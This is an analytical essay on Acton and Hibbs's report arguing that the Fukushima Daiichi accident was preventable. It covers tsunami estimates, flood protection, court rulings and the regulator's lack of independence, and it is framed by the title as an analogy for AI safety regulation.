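# Acton and Hibbs's "Why Fukushima Was Preventable" and its lessons for AI safety regulation

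## The accident and the Carnegie report

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident began on March 11, 2011, when a tsunami flooded a six-reactor power station on Japan's northeastern coast and knocked out the electricity and the pumps that cooled its fuel. Over the following days, the fuel in three reactors melted, explosions tore open three reactor buildings, and radioactive material spread over land and sea. It was the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl in 1986.

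A year later, two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, rejected the view that nature was to blame. In *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, Acton and Hibbs (2012) argued that the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated Japan's reactors, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant, had fallen behind international practice in guarding against tsunamis. Their case is about nuclear power, so it bears on the dispute over independent AI regulators only by analogy, as an example of a company and its regulator missing the same danger. How far the analogy holds depends on what failed and why.

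### From earthquake to meltdown

The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m., about 80 kilometers off the coast of Sendai. At magnitude 9.0, it was the largest on record in Japan. Units 1, 2 and 3 of the plant were running, and units 4, 5 and 6 were down for maintenance. Sensors detected the shaking and triggered the control rods, which stopped the chain reaction in all three running reactors. A reactor still needs cooling after that, because the radioactive material in its core keeps decaying and giving off heat, and the cooling systems need electricity to run or at least to be controlled. The earthquake had cut all six power lines from the grid, but the plant's emergency diesel generators started as designed and supplied electricity for most of the next hour.

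Acton and Hibbs write that the tsunami arrived about 45 minutes after the earthquake. In 2015, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy and safety, published a fuller account, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, with the help of some 180 experts. It distinguishes two waves, the first of which arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake and did not get past the plant's barriers. The second wave, which was the largest, arrived some ten minutes later and flooded the site.

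The water destroyed the seawater pumps on the shore. These pumps carried the reactors' heat to the ocean, the plant's "ultimate heat sink" (where a reactor's heat finally goes), and also cooled most of the diesel generators. Eleven of the twelve generators then in service failed, which Acton and Hibbs attribute to the loss of cooling water. The IAEA, however, counts 13 generators in all, three of them air-cooled and so not dependent on seawater. One of the three, at unit 6, kept running. The other two appeared undamaged but were useless because water had reached their switchgear in a basement. International House of Japan (2026) also describes a flooded underground switchboard. It therefore seems that protecting the seawater pumps alone would not have kept the power on.

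Units 1 to 5 had now lost all alternating-current power, from the grid and from their own generators, a condition engineers call a station blackout. Batteries should have kept instruments and valves working for eight hours. In units 1, 2 and 4, the flood disabled the batteries or their connections within about 15 minutes, but unit 3's batteries lasted more than a day.

From here the three reactors went different ways. Unit 1 depended on an isolation condenser, a device that passes steam through a tank of water and lets the condensed water run back into the reactor by gravity. Operators had been switching it on and off, as their procedures required, to avoid cooling the reactor vessel too fast, and it happened to be off when the power failed. Units 2 and 3 had pumps that ran on the reactor's own steam. The one in unit 2 worked for about 68 hours with no power and nobody controlling it, although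 its designers had asked only four hours of it. Unit 3 kept some cooling for about 35 hours. Acton and Hibbs reproduce estimates by NISA and TEPCO of what followed, in hours after the earthquake:

| Stage (NISA's estimate / TEPCO's estimate) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water no longer covers the fuel | 2 / 3 | 75 / 75 | 41 / 40 |
| Damage to the fuel begins | 3 / 4 | 77 / 77 | 44 / 42 |
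| Damage to the reactor vessel begins | 5 / 15 | 80 / 109 | 79 / 66 |

The two sets of times closely agree on when the fuel failed, but not on when it began to damage the steel vessel around it. Later IAEA work largely kept the times for units 2 and 3, but put the start of core damage in unit 1 at four or five hours after the tsunami, slightly later than either figure in the table.

As the fuel overheated, its zirconium casing reacted with steam and produced hydrogen. The gas exploded in the unit 1 building on March 12, in unit 3 on March 14 and in unit 4 on March 15. It had reached unit 4 from unit 3 through shared venting pipes. The unit 1 explosion damaged a power supply and a seawater injection line that workers had just finished connecting. In June 2011 the Japanese government estimated that the plant had released about 15 percent as much radiation into the air as Chernobyl. No one died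 of direct radiation exposure in the crisis, according to International House of Japan, while the earthquake and tsunami killed more than 15,000 people across the country.

The accident displaced fewer people than Acton and Hibbs reported. They wrote that over 300,000 residents had evacuated from the vicinity, but their endnote cites a government count of evacuees across all of Japan in February 2012. Such counts seem to include everyone displaced by the earthquake and tsunami. *Recovery postponed* (2017), a case study from the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, cites the Japanese Reconstruction Agency's estimate that the earthquake, tsunami and radiation together displaced about 470,000 people. The agency's figures for February 2016, in *The State of Recovery in Tōhoku’s Disaster-Stricken Areas*, show 174,000 people still displaced, of whom only 98,000 came from Fukushima Prefecture.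 A better figure for the nuclear accident is about 160,000, the peak given in Fukushima Prefecture's *Transition of the number of evacuees* (2026), which includes people who left voluntarily from outside the official zones. On May 1, 2026, 22,625 of the prefecture's people were still evacuees. The mistake roughly doubles one measure of the harm but does not affect the argument about prevention.

### Why the water reached everything

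The plant's elevations explain most of the failure. The seawater pumps stood about 4 meters above sea level and the main buildings about 10 meters. The plant's own gauge did not survive, but computer reconstructions put the tsunami's height at about 13 meters just before landfall. Its run-up, the height above sea level it reached on land, was 14 to 15 meters over much of the site and more than 17 in a few places. So the pumps were about 10 meters underwater, and water stood 4 or 5 meters deep around buildings that housed generators, batteries and switchgear on their lower floors.

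Engineers design a plant to withstand a particular worst case, its "design basis." Fukushima Daiichi's license assumed a tsunami of 3.1 meters, which TEPCO voluntarily raised to 5.7 meters in 2002. The pumps stood higher than 3.1 meters but lower than 5.7. Acton and Hibbs say the plant had no proper seawall, only a breakwater to keep the harbor calm for ships, whereas the IAEA describes seawalls built for a tsunami of 5.5 meters. Neither would have stopped the 2011 tsunami. The administration buildings sat on a cliff at about 35 meters, the natural height of the site before builders excavated ground for the reactors.

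Nuclear plants rely on defense in depth, several layers of protection that are supposed to fail independently. At Fukushima Daiichi, the layers shared a vulnerability to flooding. A plant can have a dozen generators and still lose power if one flood can reach nearly all of them, or the rooms their current passes through. The earthquake's shaking exceeded the design basis at several units, but the IAEA found no sign that it had harmed the main safety features. It credited the generous margins that Japanese engineers had allowed for earthquakes, though they had not done the same for floods.

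### The company and its overseers

TEPCO owned and operated the plant and did its own studies of the tsunami danger. NISA, which licensed and inspected the plant, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The same ministry's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy was responsible for promoting nuclear power. A separate body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the guidelines that NISA used to review plants and was supposed to act as a check on NISA. NISA got technical expertise from a support agency, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), which employed safety experts from the industry.

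The IAEA concluded that it was not fully clear which of these organizations could issue binding instructions on a safety problem without delay. Acton and Hibbs list several possible causes of the accident, including NISA's lack of independence from the industry and from the ministry officials who promoted nuclear power. In September 2012, six months after their paper appeared, Japan replaced the arrangement with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA).

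### What Acton and Hibbs claim

James Acton has a doctorate in theoretical physics and worked on nuclear policy, mostly disarmament. Mark Hibbs had spent over twenty years as a reporter for trade publications such as *Nucleonics Week*. They worked from the early findings of the IAEA and a Japanese government committee, and from TEPCO's own analyses. They also interviewed officials, executives and safety experts in Japan and elsewhere, nearly all of whom they left unnamed. The official inquiries had not yet published their final reports.

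Acton and Hibbs use "preventable" to make two claims, with different degrees of confidence. The first is that TEPCO and NISA "might" have predicted the scale of what happened if they had followed international standards for assessing tsunami risk. Acton and Hibbs say they chose "might" over "would" because warning signs are easy to find after a disaster and natural hazards are hard to predict. They keep "might" even though TEPCO had run a simulation in 2008 that pointed to a far larger wave.

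Acton and Hibbs make their other claim, about engineering, more firmly. They write that the plant "would have withstood the tsunami" if TEPCO had already upgraded it to state-of-the-art standards. The measures they have in mind are fairly ordinary: generators and batteries on higher ground or in watertight bunkers, watertight connections between these and the safety systems, and better protection for the seawater pumps or a second way to remove heat.

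The engineering claim does not depend on anyone having forecast a 14-meter flood, because a bunkered generator can survive water whose height nobody predicted. Several European countries had strengthened their plants in roughly this way after a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France in 1999. But the claim covers only what would have happened to an upgraded plant, not why TEPCO would have paid for the upgrade. Either TEPCO had to believe in the danger, which leads back to the "might," or a regulator had to require protection whatever TEPCO believed, so much of the case depends on the regulator.

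The "would" also deserves some caution. It appears in the summary, but in the body Acton and Hibbs more often write that the plant "could" have survived, and they support this largely with the judgment of the experts they interviewed. Three days after the paper came out, they published a newspaper version that combined the two claims. In *Fukushima Could Have Been Prevented*, Acton and Hibbs (2012) wrote that if the company and the agency had followed international standards, "the Fukushima accident would have been prevented." The longer paper defends a weaker thesis and is the better guide to what they can support.

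### The operators, and nuclear power itself

Acton and Hibbs place little blame on the control room operators. They disagree with the Japanese government's committee, whose interim report of December 2011 criticized the operators of units 1 and 3 for delays in emergency cooling. One reason is how quickly the accident developed. The operators of unit 1 lost all their instruments when the tsunami hit and had almost none for nearly three hours, by which time fuel damage was imminent. Conditions were also dreadful. Workers scavenged batteries from their own cars to power the control panels, each control room had a single wired telephone line to the on-site emergency center, and many workers did not know whether their families were alive. Acton and Hibbs argue that under such stress, emergency measures work only if a plant has prepared them in advance, drilled them extensively and made them independent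 of outside help, none of which Fukushima Daiichi had done.

The argument that the accident moved too fast for the operators holds up for unit 1, even on the IAEA's later timing, which gives them an extra hour or two. They tried to restart the isolation condenser that evening without success, and pressure in the reactor was too high for fire pumps to push water in. The argument is weaker for unit 3, where the operators deliberately shut down a working cooling system after about a day and a half because they feared it would break and leak radioactive steam. They expected to switch to a fire pump but could not get the pressure down, and left the core without cooling for more than four hours. In their defense, TEPCO had not trained its staff for anything like this, and its accident guidelines did not cover it. This shifts the responsibility to the years before the tsunami, where Acton and Hibbs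 also place it.

They also deny that the accident exposed a fatal flaw in nuclear power. Critics had argued that reactors are too dangerous to accept because nature is unpredictable. Acton and Hibbs grant that the safety record needs to improve a great deal. Chernobyl and Fukushima amount to one major release of radiation for about every 7,500 years of reactor operation, and an IAEA advisory group thought that best practice should make such releases some fifteen times rarer. But they think known remedies would have dealt with the causes of Fukushima, as with those of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, the American accident of 1979. They point to four other plants, in France, India, Japan and the United States, where a flood or an earthquake had exceeded the design basis since 1999 and every running reactor had shut down safely.

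The four safe shutdowns are some evidence that safety margins usually hold, but in each case experts had also set the worst case too low. An accident is preventable if the means of preventing it existed, but companies and regulators may still not use those means, in Japan or elsewhere. After Fukushima, Acton and Hibbs report, French regulators prepared about a hundred new rules, expected to cost 10 billion euros, for a reactor fleet that had already been through one round of flood upgrades.

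## Could the accident have been foreseen and prevented?

The 3.1-meter design basis in Fukushima Daiichi's license came from a single tsunami, which crossed the Pacific after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. TEPCO's later figure of 5.7 meters came from a computer method for estimating tsunamis that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional body, published in 2002. The society's tsunami subcommittee included researchers from TEPCO and other power companies. NISA neither updated the license nor checked the analysis. A senior official told Acton and Hibbs that the agency had never commissioned or reviewed a study of tsunami run-up at the plant.

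TEPCO continued its calculations and got very different results. The tsunami researchers Synolakis and Kânoğlu collected most of the figures below in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (2015).

| Date | Earthquake assumed | Water level at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Original license | Chile, 1960 (measured) | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | About magnitude 7.5, nearby | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Repeat of an earthquake in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
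| 2008 | The earthquake of 1896, moved south to the sea off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m, and up to 15.7 m at the site's southeast edge |
| 2009 | Newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| March 11, 2011 | Actual, magnitude 9.0 | About 13 m before landfall, 14–15 m over much of the site |

### The warnings

Acton and Hibbs think the clearest warnings were procedural: Japan's method of assessing tsunamis lagged behind international standards, TEPCO did not apply even that method in full, and NISA showed little concern. They also cite sediment layers that Japanese researchers found around Miyagi, the prefecture north of Fukushima, in the decade before the accident. The researchers concluded that massive tsunamis had flooded the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869. Under IAEA guidance, plants should prepare for earthquakes and tsunamis that may come only once in ten thousand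 years, so they should have prepared for a thousand-year event. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out that a Soviet catalogue of 1974 already listed the tsunami of 869 and cited 19 earlier studies of it, so the evidence was older than TEPCO's defenders have acknowledged.

If such a flood happens on average once every *T* years, and the risk is the same every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*n*. Over 40 years, the initial operating period of unit 1, a thousand-year flood has a chance of about 3.9 percent, and a ten-thousand-year flood about 0.4 percent. The IAEA's target for existing reactors is severe core damage no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. If a thousand-year flood is sure to cause such damage at a plant, the plant exceeds that limit tenfold from flooding alone, even though a manager could reasonably expect never to see the flood. The formula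 may also understate the risk. Strain builds up on a fault between earthquakes, so the risk may grow with time, and by 2011 more than 1,100 years had passed since the last such earthquake.

When TEPCO simulated a repeat of the 869 earthquake, the water rose to about 9 meters, enough to flood the pumps but not the ground at 10 meters where the reactor buildings stood. The 15.7-meter figure came from a different calculation, described in the official translation of a 2022 ruling in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court*. In 2002 a government earthquake committee had concluded that an earthquake like that of 1896, which struck farther north, could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, the undersea boundary where one plate slides under another. A TEPCO affiliate simulated the 1896 earthquake as if it had struck off Fukushima, and in April 2008 reported water up to 15.7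 meters high and as much as 2.6 meters deep around unit 4. Acton and Hibbs seem to have merged the two calculations, since they write that the 2008 simulations assumed a repeat of 869. They argue that TEPCO should have followed up the simulations at once because they rested on a real historical earthquake. This argument is a little weaker than it appears, because the larger figure depended on a disputed view of where such an earthquake could occur.

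TEPCO's response is harder to defend than its doubts. It studied countermeasures for a few months, then decided in July 2008 to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to examine the question instead. It did not report the result to NISA until March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami. In November 2010, at a symposium sponsored by NISA's own technical support agency, it had presented a new study with a maximum tsunami height of 5.7 meters and declared that the plant's safety was confirmed.

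Synolakis and Kânoğlu found mistakes in that last study that they think any experienced tsunami engineer would have caught. In the study, a magnitude 9.5 earthquake off Chile and a magnitude 7.5 earthquake just offshore produced almost identical waves, 4.4 meters high. TEPCO added only 1.3 meters for the tide. It apparently did not calculate how far the wave would climb, although a long wave that meets a vertical wall can reach more than twice its original height. Its grid of 20-meter squares was also too coarse to capture the breakwaters of a harbor only a few hundred meters across.

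Synolakis and Kânoğlu also criticize part of Acton and Hibbs's Carnegie report, which they otherwise call excellent. The report attributes the height of the tsunami partly to earlier waves bouncing off the land and reinforcing the largest one. They reply that this needs fairly regular waves striking vertical walls, and that the shape of the seabed or the land is a more likely cause of any large local differences. The error does not affect the report's argument about warnings.

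### The case that nobody could have known

The earthquake surprised nearly all seismologists. In January 2011 the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters repeated its long-standing forecast of a 99 percent chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi within thirty years. The actual earthquake released around 180 times as much energy. Even the headquarters' bolder 2002 forecast was for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, which would have released less than a twentieth of the energy of the actual one.

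That forecast was in doubt. The committee graded its reliability C, or "slightly low," in 2003. In 2006 another government body excluded earthquakes off Fukushima from its disaster planning because it had no record of large ones recurring there. The civil engineers' method placed no tsunami source there either, and Fukushima Prefecture planned its evacuations around a tsunami of 5 meters. An executive who saw the 15.7-meter figure in 2008 could find respectable experts on both sides. Acton and Hibbs concede much of this, including how hard it is to tell which of the many new geological studies matter.

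These facts are good evidence that nobody could have predicted a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, but weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen the flood. Water above 10 meters was enough to endanger the plant, and TEPCO had already calculated that a tsunami could exceed that height. Disagreement among experts about whether a great earthquake could happen offshore was not a reason to wait, because it meant that TEPCO could not rule one out. Synolakis and Kânoğlu say the accepted practice was to assume that the largest known earthquake could strike anywhere along the coast, an idea that a Japanese seismologist had proposed in 1975. On that basis, TEPCO should have designed for at least magnitude 8.2.

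TEPCO did search the coast for tsunami deposits. By one account it found none, and by another it found some north of the plant, up to 4 meters above sea level, and dismissed them. A seismologist later observed that the site would hardly show damage from ancient tsunamis, because a high cliff had stood there until TEPCO cut it down. The word "might" in the Carnegie report therefore seems about right. A careful company could have foreseen that a tsunami would flood the site, though probably not the extent of the flooding.

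### What other plants had

In December 1999 a storm surge at high tide flooded two reactors at Blayais, in southwestern France, and cut part of their power. French regulators treated it as a failure of the whole method of assessing flood risk. They ordered all nineteen French nuclear stations to reassess the danger and waterproof the rooms that held emergency equipment, and some had to raise their dikes. The work took seven years and cost the owner, Electricité de France, 110 million euros, or about 6 million per station. Japanese experts knew about Blayais but, according to Japanese industry officials, did not rigorously reexamine flood protection at their own plants.

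German rules required every plant to have a group of bunkered generators in addition to the ordinary ones. Taiwan's Chinshan plant, built in the 1970s, had essentially the same design as Fukushima Daiichi's units 2 and 3, but it stood on ground 12 meters above the sea, with two gas turbines at 22 meters and water reservoirs at 62 meters. A flood of 14 or 15 meters would have covered that ground too, but it would not have reached the turbines or the reservoirs.

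The closest comparison is Tokai-2, a Japanese plant about 100 miles down the coast. Its owner was building walls around the two pits that held its seawater pumps and sealing the gaps where pipes entered them. Workers finished one wall on March 9, 2011, two days before the tsunami. Water got into the pit whose pipe gaps were still open and disabled a pump that cooled one emergency generator. The sealed pit stayed dry, which saved the other two generators. Acton and Hibbs think the plant would almost certainly have lost all three without the work. However, the tsunami there reached 5.4 meters, and the plant had prepared for 5.7. Tokai-2 therefore shows that a company can protect a plant by acting promptly on a roughly correct estimate, but it doesn't show that the same measures would have coped with a wave twice as high as expected.

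Individual examples can be cherry-picked, so a broader comparison helps. *The Fukushima disaster and Japan's nuclear plant vulnerability in comparative perspective* (Lipscy, Kushida and Incerti, 2013) identifies three features that mattered early on at the Japanese plants the tsunami hit: plant height, seawall height, and the location and protection of backup generators. It then compares these features, along with past tsunami run-up, at 89 coastal plants around the world. Japanese plants were relatively unprotected by international standards, but protection varied widely both within Japan and elsewhere. It was especially poor at older plants and those owned by the largest utilities. Fukushima Daiichi was an old plant owned by TEPCO, one of those utilities. These results support Acton and Hibbs's view of how Japan compared with other countries, but the variation within Japan suggests that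 national practice explains only part of the problem.

"International best practice" also varied between countries. Acton and Hibbs report that the only French reactor with an alternate heat sink was still under construction, and that German rules did not require one. Since 1988, the United States had required plants to withstand a station blackout for four to eight hours, but some senior European experts thought the Fukushima units probably met that standard. One of them said that many American plants had no stronger on-site power. A regulator that copied American blackout rules or German heat sink rules might therefore have changed little at Fukushima Daiichi.

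So the best practice in the Carnegie report partly combines measures from different countries, with bunkers from Germany, flood barriers from France and elevation from Taiwan. The charge that Japan lagged is still strong on flooding, because France had publicly demonstrated the problem and the remedy a decade earlier. Japanese officials came to accept the wider charge that Japan had fallen behind on safety. Kingston, in *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*, quotes the chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission telling parliament in February 2012 that while global standards improved, "we wasted our time coming up with excuses" for not meeting them.

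### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have since gone over the same evidence in three sets of cases, and have answered different questions.

| Case | Court | What it judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents against the state | Sendai High Court, 2020 | Foresight and prevention | State liable |
| | Supreme Court, 2022 | Prevention | State not liable |
| Criminal trial of executives | Tokyo District Court, 2019; Tokyo High Court, 2023; Supreme Court, 2025 | Foresight | Acquitted |
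| Shareholders against executives | Tokyo District Court, 2022 | Foresight and prevention | Four executives liable |
| | Tokyo High Court, 2025 | Apparently foresight | Order reversed |

In its 2022 decision, the Supreme Court majority found that the state's inaction had not caused the damage. It did not rule on whether the accident was foreseeable, though people often cite the decision as proof that it was not. It even called the 15.7-meter estimate reasonable, with a margin for safety. The majority reasoned that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act, the company would most likely have built a seawall to fit that estimate. In that estimate, water came over the southeast side of the site, so the wall would have been concentrated there. The real tsunami also came over the east side, and stood up to 5.5 meters deep around buildings where the estimate had 2.6 meters at most. The plant would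 probably have flooded anyway.

The majority's conclusion depends on the assumption that TEPCO would have built a seawall and nothing else. Justice Kanno, who agreed with the majority, defended this assumption by saying that no expert seemed to have seriously proposed other protection before the accident. That is hard to reconcile with the French program or the sealed pump pits at Tokai-2. Justice Miura, the only dissenter among the four justices, noted that some plants in Japan and abroad already had a degree of waterproofing. Miura argued that a seawall takes years to build, so a company that keeps its reactors running in the meantime must protect the emergency power some other way. TEPCO had never published the estimate, so the experts had nothing to discuss.

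Justice Kusano, also in the majority, considered what would have happened if the smaller, predicted earthquake had come instead. Kusano concluded that most of the emergency generators would have failed, but that the reactors would probably have kept their cooling because the shaking would have been too weak to cut the plant off from the grid. That conclusion relied on lucky details, such as construction work that had unit 3 drawing power through unit 2, and Kusano admitted being "filled with horror" at how much depended on chance.

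Prosecutors charged three former Tepco executives with negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mainly sick and elderly evacuees. In 2019 the trial judge acquitted them, finding that they could not have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami (World Nuclear News, *Court clears three former Tepco executives*). The Supreme Court made the acquittals of the two surviving defendants final in March 2025 and agreed that the accident was unpredictable, according to The Japan Times (2025).

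A civil court had meanwhile looked at the same forecast and the same 15.7 meters and reached the opposite view. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, about $94 billion. Yamaguchi (2022), in *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*, reports its finding that they knew the risk and could have prevented the disaster. The court described the decision of July 2008 to seek further study as "unforgivable," according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The Tokyo High Court cancelled the order on June 6, 2025, as the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, records in *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*

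The later rulings favor the executives on the question of foresight. They are some evidence against Acton and Hibbs, but weaker evidence than the word "unpredictable" suggests. A court needs more proof to punish or bankrupt an individual than an engineer needs to conclude that a nuclear plant's generators should have been somewhere less likely to flood.

### Protection against the wrong wave

Acton and Hibbs's claim that better engineering could have prevented the accident relies on protection that works even when the tsunami estimate is wrong. Some of their measures do this better than others.

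A seawall loses much of its value once water comes over it, and watertight doors also depend on the flood estimate. A door two meters high at ground level bears nearly three times as much force in still water 5.5 meters deep as in water 2.6 meters deep, so doors built for the 2008 estimate would have needed a large safety margin. Miura thought they would have had one, and that even an overtopped seawall would have reduced the flooding. The buildings' outer walls and pillars did survive. But no one tested such doors at Fukushima Daiichi, and the dissent concludes only that these measures would probably have worked.

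Putting equipment on higher ground leaves more room for error in predicting a tsunami's height. A generator on the hill behind the reactors stays dry whether the wave is 6 meters or 15. Units 5 and 6 provide some evidence, because they stood 3 meters higher than the others. The water around their buildings was only about 0.5 to 1.5 meters deep, one air-cooled generator kept running, and operators connected both units to it. Neither reactor melted down, although both had already been shut down for maintenance and so gave off less heat. At Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometers south, the tsunami knocked out nine of twelve generators, but one line from the grid survived, and the reactors there also avoided meltdown.

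The US National Research Council, which advises the American government, doubted that raising the generators, batteries and switchgear would have been enough to prevent the accident. Synolakis and Kânoğlu dismiss this view as too generous to TEPCO. They think generators just 6 meters above the base of the plant would probably have survived, and that putting them there would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also think that with generators on the hill, workers could have restored power "within hours" even if the flood had torn the cables.

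Restoring power within hours would have been soon enough for units 2 and 3, which kept some cooling for a day and a half or more. It might have been too late for unit 1, where estimates of when the fuel began to fail range from about two to five hours after the tsunami. Flooded switchgear had made two apparently undamaged generators useless, so moving the generators alone might well have saved units 2 and 3 but not unit 1. The claim that the plant "would have withstood the tsunami" would be justified only if TEPCO had protected the whole path from generator to cooling system, as Acton and Hibbs recommend.

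### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have expected an accident to happen some other way even if this one had been prevented. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that the parts of some technologies interact in ways that designers and operators cannot fully anticipate, and that these technologies are also "tightly coupled," meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow concluded that small faults in such systems will sooner or later combine into a disaster, and that added safety devices can increase the danger by adding complexity. In a 2011 essay, *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow granted that better regulation, design and training prevent some accidents, but held that certain systems are too dangerous to exist because no effort can make them safe.

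Perrow's theory better explains why the accident was so hard to stop than why it began. Parts of the accident fit the theory well, such as the spread of hydrogen from unit 3 to unit 4 and the damage that the unit 1 explosion did to the repairs. The start fits badly, because a flooded basement is easy to understand and this one cause disabled nearly everything at once. Engineers know how to prevent that by separating equipment.

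John Downer, who studies how experts assess the reliability of technology, raised a subtler objection in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014). Governments accept nuclear power partly because experts say they can calculate how rarely a reactor will fail badly. A meltdown ought to damage that claim, but Downer argued that it survives because people explain each accident in ways that don't cast doubt on the calculations for other reactors. They say that the event was beyond what the plant was built for, the plant was unlike others, someone broke the rules, or engineers have since fixed the fault. Each explanation may be partly true, but together they prevent any accident from counting as evidence against the method.

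Acton and Hibbs are open to this criticism because they blame a lagging company and regulator and find no fatal flaw in nuclear power. Yet before 2011, outsiders did not see Japan as lagging. Synolakis and Kânoğlu quote a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that ranked Japan's tsunami assessments among "the most advanced in the world." If foreign regulators could not tell good practice from bad before the accident, the advice to follow best practice is less useful than it sounds.

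Downer's argument does not show that the accident was unpreventable, and an operator can waterproof a switch room without trusting a probability estimate. Perrow's view is also compatible with Acton and Hibbs's, because an accident that could be prevented at any one plant may still be likely to happen at some plant. Suppose twelve coastal plants each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a flood they cannot withstand. Over 40 years, the chance that at least one of them has such a flood is about 38 percent. If every plant is protected against all but a 1-in-10,000-year flood, that chance falls to about 5 percent.

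## Was the regulator to blame, and does independence help?

Acton and Hibbs hold NISA and TEPCO jointly responsible for leaving Fukushima Daiichi unprotected, but they are much less sure why the two failed. They write that Japanese experts had reached no consensus on who was to blame, and that their own paper "does not intend to provide conclusive answers."

### The causes in the Carnegie report

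Critics had said for years that NISA's place inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power deterred it from making and enforcing rules. Acton and Hibbs take this criticism seriously, but they think the agency's dependence on the industry was "perhaps even more problematic." They describe two customs that tied regulators to companies. In *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"), senior regulators moved into top jobs at the utilities, which gave them a reason not to offend a future employer. In *amaagari* ("ascent to heaven"), industry safety experts went to work for NISA's technical support agency. Those on loan from a company may hesitate to criticize it, and even those who have left the industry may share its blind spots.

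Acton and Hibbs don't want regulators to do without industry experts, because Japan had few experts outside the industry. In a newspaper article, *Preventing Another Fukushima* (2012), they wrote that Japan had stopped amakudari (regulators taking jobs in industry) but not amaagari (industry experts taking jobs at the regulator), and that legislation alone could not produce a new generation of independent experts.

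The other causes Acton and Hibbs describe have less to do with independence. Japan's nuclear officials concentrated on earthquakes, and a NISA official said much of the agency's funding went to earthquake safety. No tsunami expert helped draft the tsunami clauses in the 2006 safety guidelines. One government official said Japan had many such experts, but the industry and the agencies had not taken their findings seriously. Others blamed TEPCO's management. Its top executives had resigned in 2002 after the company and NISA confirmed that staff had falsified reports to regulators for over a decade, including the result of a leak test on a reactor containment at Fukushima Daiichi. Staff at other utilities had done similar things, though apparently less often.

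NISA also believed that a severe accident could not happen, a belief that Acton and Hibbs call its "most fundamental failing" in the newspaper article. Safety rules required a plant to cope with a "short-term" loss of power, which the industry took to mean thirty minutes or less. Japanese utilities even faced unlimited liability for accidents, apparently because they had asked for it to show local people how confident they were.

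The right remedy depends on which of these causes was at work. Independence should have helped if NISA kept quiet because it feared the ministry or the utilities. But if its staff sincerely thought a meltdown was impossible, an independent NISA might have been just as passive. It is also unclear what NISA could have ordered, since some officials told Acton and Hibbs that the agency had no authority to impose tsunami standards, while some industry executives insisted that it did.

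### The charge of capture

Acton and Hibbs never use the term "regulatory capture," which means that a regulator has come to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Four months later, NAIIC, a commission led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, made that charge. It was the Japanese parliament's first independent commission of inquiry, and it interviewed more than 1,000 people. Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018) review its evidence in *Examining Regulatory Capture*.

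According to the commission, the utilities lobbied through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. They feared that new safety requirements would interfere with their operations and weaken their position in lawsuits. The regulators had assured the public that the plants were safe, so a new rule that suggested otherwise could have hurt them too. NISA left measures against severe accidents to the companies' discretion, and no law required back-fitting, which means bringing old plants up to new standards.

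The best evidence against the regulator, NISA, is that it let TEPCO postpone a safety report. After the guidelines changed in 2006, NISA told the utilities to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO filed interim reports in 2009, then decided internally to move its final report from June 2009 to January 2016. NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcing against earthquakes and tacitly accepted the delay. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had not done the reinforcement at units 1 to 3.

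The missing reinforcement may not have mattered. The IAEA's findings do not support the Kurokawa commission's suspicion, based on indirect evidence, that the earthquake damaged unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The delay still mattered, because the 2006 guidelines were the first to mention tsunamis explicitly. By putting off the review, TEPCO presumably also put off having to defend its tsunami estimate.

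TEPCO kept its 15.7-meter estimate from NISA for almost three years, which fits the charge of capture less well. A company that controlled its regulator would have had little need to hide anything, unless it wanted to spare the agency an awkward document. The secrecy fits better with the broader definition of capture that the political scientist Kazuto Suzuki uses in the conclusion to a private commission's ten-year review of the accident, *Creating the “shape of this country”*. By his definition, firms can control a regulator because they know more than it does, so a company can capture an agency by keeping it ignorant, with or without collusion.

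### The company that built higher

The Onagawa plant, about 75 miles north of Fukushima Daiichi, belonged to a different utility, Tohoku Electric, but had the same regulator. The tsunami devastated the town of Onagawa, but the plant escaped serious damage, although it lost four of its five power lines. Acton and Hibbs report that before construction, a civil engineer at the company who knew the local history of tsunamis had insisted on moving the site higher and farther from the sea. The margin was small, because the wave there reached about 13 meters and the earthquake had lowered the ground by about a meter, to a little under 14.

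Onagawa is good evidence against TEPCO, because it shows that nothing in the Japanese system stopped a company from taking tsunamis seriously. One official suggested to Acton and Hibbs that Tohoku Electric did so because local people took part in its decisions, whereas TEPCO made its decisions at headquarters in Tokyo. Onagawa is weaker evidence against NISA, since both companies chose their sites decades before the agency was founded in 2001.

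The Onagawa case doesn't excuse the regulator either. If a plant's safety depends on which engineer happened to work for its owner, some plants will be safe and others won't. A binding minimum standard is meant to protect the people who live near the unsafe ones.

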